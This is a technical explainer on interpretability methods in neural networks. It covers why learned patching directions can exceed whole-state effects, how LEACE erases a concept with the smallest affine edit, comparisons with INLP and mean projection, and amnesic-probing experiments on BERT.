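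The two groups mostly agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the learned direction gave the predicted answer in 70% of swaps in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They traced the position signal mainly to the attention heads in layer 8. The ICLR 2024 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also lists Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as an author.

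Researchers still disagree about what the MLP direction is. The MLP might contain two position signals that cancel, in which case the patch would expose one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because it would require near-exact cancellation in many layers, and because random weights produce the same effect. The −8% result can't rule out cancellation, since it measures only the net effect. But the net effect is the relevant measure for whether the model's answers on ordinary prompts depend on the position signal in this MLP, and it doesn't push the answer towards the other name.

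### How a part can exceed the whole

In the table above, patching even the well-supported direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which gives the change in the score per unit of change in each entry of the activation. To first order, meaning that one ignores any curvature in the network's response, whole-state patching changes the score by $w^\top \Delta$. Directional patching adds $d\,d^\top\Delta$ to the activation, so it changes the score by

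$$(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the remaining directions together move the score the opposite way.

For a two-dimensional activation with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, $(0.924, 0.383)$, adds $(0.854, 0.354)$ to the activation, for an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction adds $(0.146, -0.354)$, for an effect of −0.207.

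The two inputs have the same second coordinate, so the movement of 0.354 along it comes entirely from the patch. Patching along the perpendicular direction as well would cancel this movement. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the bisector isolates the concept more cleanly.

If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, whole-state patching has no effect, because the output does not depend on the only coordinate that differs. Patching along the new bisector, $(0.707, 0.707)$, adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the state and changes the output by 0.5. This is an example of the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe, since the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

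For a gradient at an angle $\theta$ to the change in the activation, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the best single direction is the bisector, and that

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1.207 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. The formula holds to first order and for angles below 90°. For an average over many pairs of inputs, it also requires that the pairs all have the same gradient direction, or that they all change the activation along the same line.

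### The effect of the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks came from six published sources and included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification.

They began at the readout, the activation at the last token after the final layer. The prediction depends only on this activation, so patching all of it has the same effect as replacing the base input with the source input. They call this the total effect and measure it as the change in the difference between the logits for the source's answer and the base's answer.

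One-dimensional DAS was trained at the readout with different objectives, from the same random starting points. Cross-entropy, a common choice, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer until that probability is close to 1. With this objective, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median patching effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

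Replacing cross-entropy with a squared error, which penalises any departure from the total effect, brought the median result to within 3.0% of that effect. The networks, data and starting points were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the cross-entropy objective.

The angle predicted how large the excess could become. On two-answer tasks, in the 13 models that do not cap their logits, the formula's median error was 2.1% to 5.6% of the largest effect the researchers could find, depending on the model. The median angle was 79.7°, so most of the difference between the two activations was perpendicular to the direction that determines the answer. At that angle, the formula gives a ratio of 3.3.

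These findings affect published comparisons of methods such as CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks that ranks methods by the size of their effects. On this benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source token positions. The swap mattered for 19 tasks, but DAS also beat whole-state patching in every published result on the other ten. Such a lead doesn't show that DAS is better at finding where a model represents a grammatical feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz also reran the sentiment study's DAS direction, which had scored 109.8%, and got 114.7% with an uncertainty band from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original score may not reflect a real excess over 100%.

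### Sites where only the learned direction has an effect

Inside the network, a single site usually carries only part of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore had to measure the effect of whole-state patching at each site, which they did at 18,221 sites for 78 tasks in the six smallest models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of those sites.

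A site may matter only in combination with another. The researchers therefore also patched each site together with one other region of the sentence at the same layer, and kept the larger of the two estimates of its contribution. At 4,300 sites, whole-state patching still had no significant positive effect, but patching the learned direction changed the output. The researchers call these sites off-route. Most of the effects at these sites were small. The median was 4% of the total effect, and nine in ten were below 43%.

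Many of these effects depend on attention. A head at the last token computes its attention to an earlier position partly from the activation there. A learned direction can raise this attention even when the natural difference between the two inputs would not. To measure this, the researchers froze all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Freezing removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at the off-route sites. With the weights frozen, whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect across all sites.

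Using the total effect as the target for the squared error didn't solve the problem inside the network, and DAS was off-route at 4,354 sites. This is unsurprising, because the objective trains the direction to produce the total effect even at a site that may contribute little or nothing to it. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the learned direction's effect stayed close to it, as did the effect of the untrained difference of means.

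### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, for the site alone and together with one other region, and give its confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and do not treat it as extra evidence about the site.
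3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also freeze attention in every case, to see how the learned effect reaches the output. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the total effect. The last row comes from a sentence about a doctor, and the others come from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

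| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | below the whole state |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | matches the whole state |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | excess, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | off-route, mostly through attention |
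| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 | off-route, mostly not through attention |

The network passes only about a tenth of the total effect through "cherished" at layer 10. Without the whole-state column, that site would look like the most important one in the review apart from the readout.

The check measures only the size of an effect, which isn't enough to identify the right direction. In the three-neuron network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so the illusory direction would pass. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though that direction has the best independent support of any direction in that study.

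Whole-state patching has limits as a reference too. Patching only some positions creates a run that mixes two inputs, and its effect can exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb of a film review at two middle layers produced about 120% of the total effect. Whole-state patching can also miss information that the network uses only in combination with several other sites. The experiments inside the network covered only one-dimensional directions, and none of the models was instruction-tuned.

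### Activations that no input produces

A directional patch usually creates an activation outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Makelov and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 small, where they measured the MLP's output along the direction to which the name-copying heads respond. The measured values barely differed between the two name orders before the patch, but differed strongly, and with the opposite sign, after it.

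Grant and colleagues (2026), whose results Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise, show that interventions can push activations off the network's normal distribution. They distinguish harmless departures, which do not affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and change behaviour. Judged by the output alone, the off-route effects look like pernicious departures, because patching the direction changes the output where patching the whole state does not.

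An unusual activation isn't enough to discredit a patch, because in the three-neuron network even the correct patch produces one. Every real input gives an activation of the form $(x, 0, x)$, but the correct patch gives $(1, 0, 5)$. Copying only the first neuron gives $(5, 0, 1)$, which no input produces either, and the output stays at 1. The illusory patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and changes the output through the dormant neuron.

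The size of the edit is no better as a warning. A directional patch never moves the activation farther than whole-state patching does, because it adds only one component of the same difference. The illusory patch moves the activation by 2.8, half the distance of the whole-state patch. To tell whether a patch is misleading, one has to know which later computations respond to the change. (Erasing a concept can produce unusual activations too.)

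### A learned gender direction on new data

In an Alignment Forum post, Fabien Roger describes training a direction for gender in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. His method adjusts the direction to reduce the KL divergence between the output after a directional patch and the output of the source run. The training prompts followed five patterns, such as "She took" and "He took", which should lead to "her" and "his".

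At first the direction seemed to generalise well. It worked on harder prompts, such as "Her favorite color is", and on French sentences, although all the training data was in English. Roger took this as some evidence that the model computes gender along this direction, but noted that a successful patch doesn't show that the direction encodes only gender.

In a later note, Roger said he was less enthusiastic about the method. It worked much less well on ordinary web text in which he had automatically swapped pronouns and names, while deleting the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Deleting a gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks. The note gives no figures, so the size of the drop is unclear.

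The result fits a pattern in the larger study, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess of learned directions persisted on new test pairs of the same construction but often disappeared when the construction or template changed. The cause may be different in Roger's case, where the narrow range of training prompts may be a better explanation because he trained the direction to match the source run, not to produce ever larger effects. Training to match the source run does not fully prevent the problem, however. DAS with a similar objective came close to the total effect at the readout but was still off-route at 3,720 sites inside the network.

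## How LEACE removes a concept

To test whether a network needs a concept, an experimenter has to remove the concept from an activation while changing as little else as possible. LEACE does this with an affine edit, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that after this edit no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. They also proved that no other affine edit achieves this with a smaller mean squared change.

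### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor, such as a linear probe, gives an activation $x$ the score $w^\top x + b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a loss, which penalises scores that don't fit the label. A constant predictor has $w = 0$, so it gives every activation the same score. If 70% of reviews are positive, the best constant predictor gives every review a 70% chance of being positive.

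Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Belrose and colleagues require this for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of any two scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training probes, are convex.

Linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. To see that equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and replace each example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average score of a class is the score of its mean activation, so equal means give every class the same score. The original predictor therefore did no better than some constant predictor.

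Equal means are also necessary. Suppose the label $z$ is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and a share $p$ of the reviews is positive. Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor gives every review the probability $p$. If one now moves $w$ slightly away from zero, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\left(\mathbb{E}[z x] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[x]\right) = -c,$$

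where $c$ is the covariance between activation and label. It has one number for each entry of the activation, which is positive if that entry tends to be higher in positive reviews. Unless $c$ is zero, a small step of $w$ towards $c$ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can beat the constant one.

EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the research group where LEACE originated, derives the link between the covariance and the class means:

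$$c = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations of the two classes. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the means are equal, and otherwise it points along the difference of means. A concept with more classes has one such covariance for each class, and all of them must be zero.

### From the condition to the formula

An affine edit has the form $r(x) = Px + b$. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the covariance between the edited activation and the label is $Pc$. The edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if $Pc = 0$.

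Many matrices satisfy this condition. Even the zero matrix does, although it turns every activation into the same vector. LEACE uses the matrix and constant with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\|r(x) - x\|^2$. Let $m$ be the mean activation and $S$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records the variance of each entry and how the entries vary together. LEACE then edits an activation as follows:

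1. **Whiten.** Subtract $m$ and multiply by $W$, the inverse square root of $S$. The resulting activations have variance 1 in every direction, and their entries are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** Take the component along $Wc$, the only direction in the whitened space that correlates with the label.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply this component by the inverse of $W$, and subtract the result from the original activation.

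Whitening makes it easy to find the smallest edit. In the whitened space, we can choose perpendicular axes with the first along $Wc$, so that only the first coordinate correlates with the label. Each entry of the original activation is its mean plus a weighted sum of these coordinates. The edited entry must have the same form, but with a weight of zero on the first coordinate. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change in an entry is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The smallest edit therefore sets the first weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

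Since this argument applies to each entry separately, the same edit is still the smallest even when some entries count more than others. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any squared distance that weights directions differently.

For a two-valued concept, the three steps reduce to

$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^\top S^+ (x - m)}{c^\top S^+ c}.$$

$S^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $S$. It equals the ordinary inverse if the activations vary in every direction, and otherwise it leaves out any direction in which they don't. The formula follows because the projection onto $Wc$ is $Wc\,c^\top W / (c^\top W W c)$ and $WW = S^+$.

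The edit measures the activation along $S^+c$ and subtracts a multiple of $c$ from it. The vector $S^+c$ contains the weights of a linear regression that predicts the label from the activation. Pont and Garth (2026) show in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* that the denominator $c^\top S^+ c$ is how much lower this regression's mean squared error is than that of a constant guess.

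Directional ablation, by contrast, reads and subtracts along the same direction, which makes it an orthogonal projection. LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that the two directions can differ. They coincide only if $c$ lies along a principal axis of the activations' variation, for example if the activations vary equally in all directions.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries,

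$$x = s\,(1, 0) + t\,(1, 1) = (s + t,\; t),$$

where the concept $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $t$ is some other information, independent of $s$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of the activation with $s$ is $c = (1, 0)$, since only the first entry depends on $s$. The mean $m$ is zero, and

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^+c = (1, -1), \qquad c^\top S^+ c = 1.$$

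The dot product of the activation $(s + t, t)$ with $(1, -1)$ is $(s + t) - t = s$, the value of the concept. LEACE subtracts $s$ along $(1, 0)$, which leaves $(t, t)$. The mean squared change to the activation is the mean of $s^2$, which is 1.

The smallest orthogonal projection that guards the concept deletes the first entry and returns $(0, t)$. Its mean squared change is the mean of $(s + t)^2$, which is 2. The projection also removes the copy of $t$ in the first entry, which LEACE keeps. If $t$ is also either +1 or −1, there are four possible activations:

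| $s$ | $t$ | Activation | After LEACE | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

After either edit, the rows for $s = +1$ contain the same activations as the rows for $s = -1$, so in this case even a nonlinear predictor could not recover $s$.

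Whitening lets LEACE remove $s$ without affecting $t$. In the original space, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which carry $s$ and $t$, are 45° apart, so deleting everything along the first also deletes part of the second. Whitening turns them into $(0.894, -0.447)$ and $(0.447, 0.894)$, which are perpendicular. For the activation $(2, 1)$, the whitened vector is $(1.342, 0.447)$, and its component along the direction for $s$ has length 1. Unwhitening that component gives $(1, 0)$, and subtracting that from the activation leaves $(1, 1)$, as in the table.

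### Using the label during the edit

Once fitted, LEACE doesn't need to know the label of a new activation. If the experimenter does know it, Oracle LEACE can make a smaller edit. It fits a regression that predicts the activation from the label and subtracts the part that the label explains. For a two-valued concept this simplifies to

$$x' = x - (z - p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the two classes are equally common, Oracle LEACE subtracts half the difference of means from activations with $z = 1$ and adds half to those with $z = 0$, which gives both classes the same mean.

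In the worked example, Oracle LEACE also returns $(t, t)$, because a linear predictor can recover $s$ exactly from the activation. The two edits differ when the activation predicts the concept imperfectly. Suppose the activation is a single number, $s$ plus independent noise with variance 3. LEACE has to replace every activation with the mean, for a mean squared change of 4, whereas Oracle LEACE subtracts only $s$, for a change of 1. In general, the mean squared change made by Oracle LEACE equals that of LEACE multiplied by the share of the label's variance that the best linear predictor explains, which is a quarter here.

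However, Oracle LEACE can make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to find, because the edit depends on the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and an activation is 1 for 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, and 0 for the rest. The best predictor using this activation is right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from the activation in positive reviews and adds 0.1 in negative ones. Positive reviews now have the values −0.1 and 0.9, and negative ones have 0.1 and 1.1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, but a nonlinear predictor can identify every label from these values.

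In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI often found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful on a frozen network, which can't learn to use the traces the edit leaves. LEACE itself can't add information about the label, because its output depends only on the activation.

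Both methods also work for continuous concepts, such as a star rating or a verb's bias towards one sentence structure. The formulas stay the same, but the covariance uses the concept's numerical value instead of a class label. The guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error.

### Earlier methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method behind the original amnesic probing experiments, removes the directions that trained classifiers use. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, give the algorithm:

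1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Delete the component of every activation along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male associations from those with female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%.

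INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the covariance. In the worked example, a regression classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. Deleting that direction gives $(t + s/2,\; t + s/2)$, which still depends on $s$. The remaining activations all lie on one line, so the second round deletes that line's direction and leaves $(0, 0)$, removing all of $t$ along with $s$. The example also shows why a linear probe may still find a concept after directional ablation along a probe's weights.

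Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead treat erasure as a game. One player minimises the loss by choosing a linear predictor, and the other maximises it by choosing an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of directions. For linear regression, they prove that the best projection removes the covariance direction $c$, and they use this result to show that INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

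They found no such formula for classification, so their method, RLACE, searches for a solution. Orthogonal projections are hard to search because each one either deletes a direction or leaves it unchanged. RLACE therefore also allows matrices that partly shrink a direction. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and one that changes the matrix to make the predictor worse, then replaces the matrix with the nearest allowed one.

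Two other methods compute an orthogonal projection directly from the data. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced one of them, spectral attribute removal, which applies singular value decomposition to the covariances between activations and labels. This gives perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they covary with the concept, and the method deletes the top ones. Shao and colleagues report that it needs relatively little labelled data.

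*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection, which is directional ablation along the difference of means. For a two-valued concept, this is the same edit as spectral attribute removal. Mean projection satisfies $Pc = 0$, so it achieves linear guardedness. Spectral attribute removal also achieves it if it deletes every direction with a nonzero covariance. Belrose and colleagues point out that the papers introducing these methods did not prove this.

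The table applies each method to the worked example. The versions of INLP and RLACE use squared error.

| Method | Edited activation | Mean squared change | Linear guardedness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $(t, t)$ | 1 | yes |
| Mean projection, spectral attribute removal, RLACE | $(0, t)$ | 2 | yes |
| INLP, one round | $(t + s/2,\; t + s/2)$ | 0.5 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 3 | yes |

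On the GloVe gender task, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on one test of bias in word associations, but most of its effects appeared after it had achieved linear guardedness. The researchers therefore doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of gender bias.

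LEACE and INLP differ more in how many dimensions they remove as the number of classes grows. For a concept with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT removes 17. Belrose and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

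LEACE also takes little computation to fit. It needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate batch by batch without storing the activations. But an oblique projection can lengthen an activation, as when LEACE turns $(0, -1)$ into $(-1, -1)$ in the worked example. An orthogonal projection never does this. When Belrose and colleagues first erased a concept at every layer of a language model, the activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing some of the orthogonal projection into the LEACE matrix when necessary. The mixture still satisfies $Pc = 0$, so it keeps the guarantee.

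### Removing gender from BERT

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on short biographies labelled with a person's profession and binary gender. They ran each biography through BERT and took the final-layer activation at the special token that marks the start of the text. Then they removed gender from these activations and trained logistic regression classifiers to recover it. Only LEACE reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but INLP did not, although both could remove up to 100 directions and LEACE removed only one. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it needs no gradient-based search.

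They also tested how well a linear classifier could predict the person's profession. Its accuracy fell only slightly after the edit, from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured gender bias as the gap between women and men in the true-positive rate, which for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier identifies as nurses. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

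When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158, leaving only about a third of the original reduction. Linear guardedness allows this because it makes the average score of women equal to that of men across all biographies, while the true-positive rate compares women and men within one profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in *Null It Out* that a linear classifier may be unable to recover gender across a whole dataset but still recover it among, say, nurses.

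### From erasing a concept to switching it

The LEACE formula can also change a concept's value, as Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, show. They first prove that directional ablation along the difference of means is a special case of LEACE. If the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, $S$ is the identity matrix and LEACE becomes

$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^\top x}{c^\top c}.$$

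Activations in real networks rarely meet these conditions. When their entries are correlated, the ablation still achieves linear guardedness, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary.

Doubling the amount that LEACE subtracts reverses the sign of the covariance with the label instead of removing it. In the worked example, this turns $(s + t,\; t)$ into $(-s + t,\; t)$, so the concept changes sign and $t$ stays the same. Gaintseva and colleagues call this edit LEACE-Switch and prove that it is the smallest affine edit that reverses the covariance. The same edit works in both directions, for example turning horses into motorcycles and motorcycles into horses.

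Their more general method, MidSteer, can change one concept into another without the reverse effect. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between the activation and the presence of the source concept, such as "horse", and $c_2$ the covariance for the target concept, such as "motorcycle". For a single pair of concepts, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^\top S^+ (x - m)}{c_1^\top S^+ c_1}.$$

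After the edit, the activation's covariance with "horse" is $c_2$, which was its covariance with "motorcycle" before the edit. If $c_2$ is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE. If $c_2$ equals $-c_1$, as happens when every example contains exactly one of the two concepts, the formula becomes LEACE-Switch.

The researchers tested this on the image generator SDXL, using a score for how well an image matches a word. On prompts for horses, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer both raised the score for "motorcycle" from 49 to 69. On prompts for motorcycles, LEACE-Switch lowered that score from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it unchanged.

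They also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. MidSteer reduced a classifier's toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch at the same strength setting. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the model became less toxic but not more helpful. These results used five times the edit in the MidSteer formula, and at that strength the covariance no longer matches the intended target.

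Switching is closer to directional patching than to erasure because it gives the concept a new value. It takes that value from average statistics over many examples, while a patch copies it from one source run.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor may still be able to predict the concept after LEACE, and most of a network's later layers are nonlinear.

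Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers loss but not always accuracy. Suppose that along some direction, 90% of positive reviews lie at 1 and 10% at −9, while 90% of negative reviews lie at −1 and 10% at 9. Both classes have mean 0, so the activations linearly guard the sentiment, and LEACE leaves them unchanged. Yet a classifier that calls every review above 0 positive is right 90% of the time. Training with cross-entropy wouldn't find this classifier, because the few extreme values would make its loss too high. The activations meet Belrose and colleagues' definition of guardedness but not the older one in *Null It Out*, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than guessing the most common class.

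The theorem also assumes that the means and covariances used to compute the edit match those of the edited data. On new data the estimates will be slightly off, and they can be badly off if the data come from a different source. In the worked example $s$ and $t$ are independent, but if they were always equal in new data, the activation $(t, t)$ that LEACE returns would equal $(s, s)$, which reveals the concept completely. The same happens within the original data if one considers only the first and last rows of the table of four activations, where $s$ and $t$ are equal.

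The edit with the smallest mean squared change may not do the least harm to a particular task, because LEACE gives changes of the same size equal weight whether or not the task depends on them. Pont and Garth compared erasure methods at settings where a linear probe could recover little of the concept. One dataset was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds tend to match the type of bird. In the group of images where the classifier was least accurate, its accuracy was 56.5% before erasure, 27.9% after INLP and 13.7% after LEACE. On the other three datasets, INLP and LEACE differed by about three points or less.

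## Removing a concept and watching behaviour

An experimenter can use an eraser such as LEACE to test whether a network does its task worse without a concept. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They used INLP as the eraser, and later studies that used LEACE instead found much smaller effects.

### The procedure

A full experiment has six steps:

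1. Run the model on labelled text, record the activations at the chosen site and train a probe for the concept. If the probe does no better than guessing the most common class, a linear eraser has nothing to remove.
2. Fit the eraser to these activations and their labels.
3. Train a new probe on the erased activations and check that it fails. The old probe's failure isn't enough, because a new one may find the concept along another direction.
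4. Run the model again, replace each activation at the site with its erased version, and let the remaining layers finish. Compare task accuracy with that of the unedited run, and compute the KL divergence between the two outputs.
5. Repeat step 4, but delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. This is the random-subspace control.
6. Give the model the correct label alongside the erased activation, retrain the layers after the site, and see whether accuracy returns.

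The random-subspace control is necessary because almost any edit does some harm. If deleting random directions reduces accuracy as much as erasing the concept does, Elazar and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the concept. The relevant quantity is therefore how much more accuracy falls when the concept is erased than when random directions are deleted.

The restoration test in step 6 checks whether the eraser has also removed information that merely accompanies the concept. Elazar and colleagues attach 32 extra numbers to each erased activation, using a different set for each value of the concept. They train these numbers and the later layers while keeping the rest of the network fixed. If accuracy returns to its original level, they take this as evidence that the missing label accounts for the damage.

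*Understanding AI from the Inside* states the procedure's two assumptions, that the concept is decodable and that the eraser can remove it without disturbing other information.

### The first experiments on BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties of words: dependency relation (a word's grammatical role, such as subject), fine-grained part of speech, coarse part of speech, named-entity type, whether the word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They erased each property after BERT's last layer, just before the model converts the activation into a word.

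For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its original accuracy was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
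| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a concept that a probe can find but the model doesn't need at that site. The probe beat the majority guess by about 25 points, yet erasing either boundary raised word accuracy slightly. For named entities, the probe beat the majority guess by only 7 points, but erasing them lowered word accuracy by 11 points, 9 more than the random control did.

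Accuracy fell by 87 points when INLP removed dependency information, but INLP deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points, so only about 5 points can be attributed to the choice of directions. This is weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction. The two part-of-speech results are stronger evidence that part-of-speech information is important, with losses of 44 and 28 points beyond the control.

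Another version of the test hid the target word behind a mask token, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Accuracy before erasure was about 57% in this version. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

This pattern makes sense because English has few determiners. Knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. The errors were also of the expected kind. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. Such specific errors are better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, because there is no obvious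 reason why general damage to the model would turn function words into nouns and verbs.

Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking the properties by importance. INLP removed 264 directions for coarse part of speech and 133 for named entities, so the two experiments differ in the size of the edit as well as the concept.

### The same test with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for the three grammatical properties and compared three erasers. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while LEACE and mean projection each needed only one per class, or 41, 45 and 12. The table shows word accuracy on unmasked BERT, with each eraser followed by its own random control.

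| Edit | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |

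With LEACE, the losses are 7, 23 and 4 points, and the random controls account for less than half a point of each. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties at its last layer, but far less than the INLP figures suggest. For the coarse part of speech, the loss beyond the control is 17 points with INLP and under 4 with LEACE.

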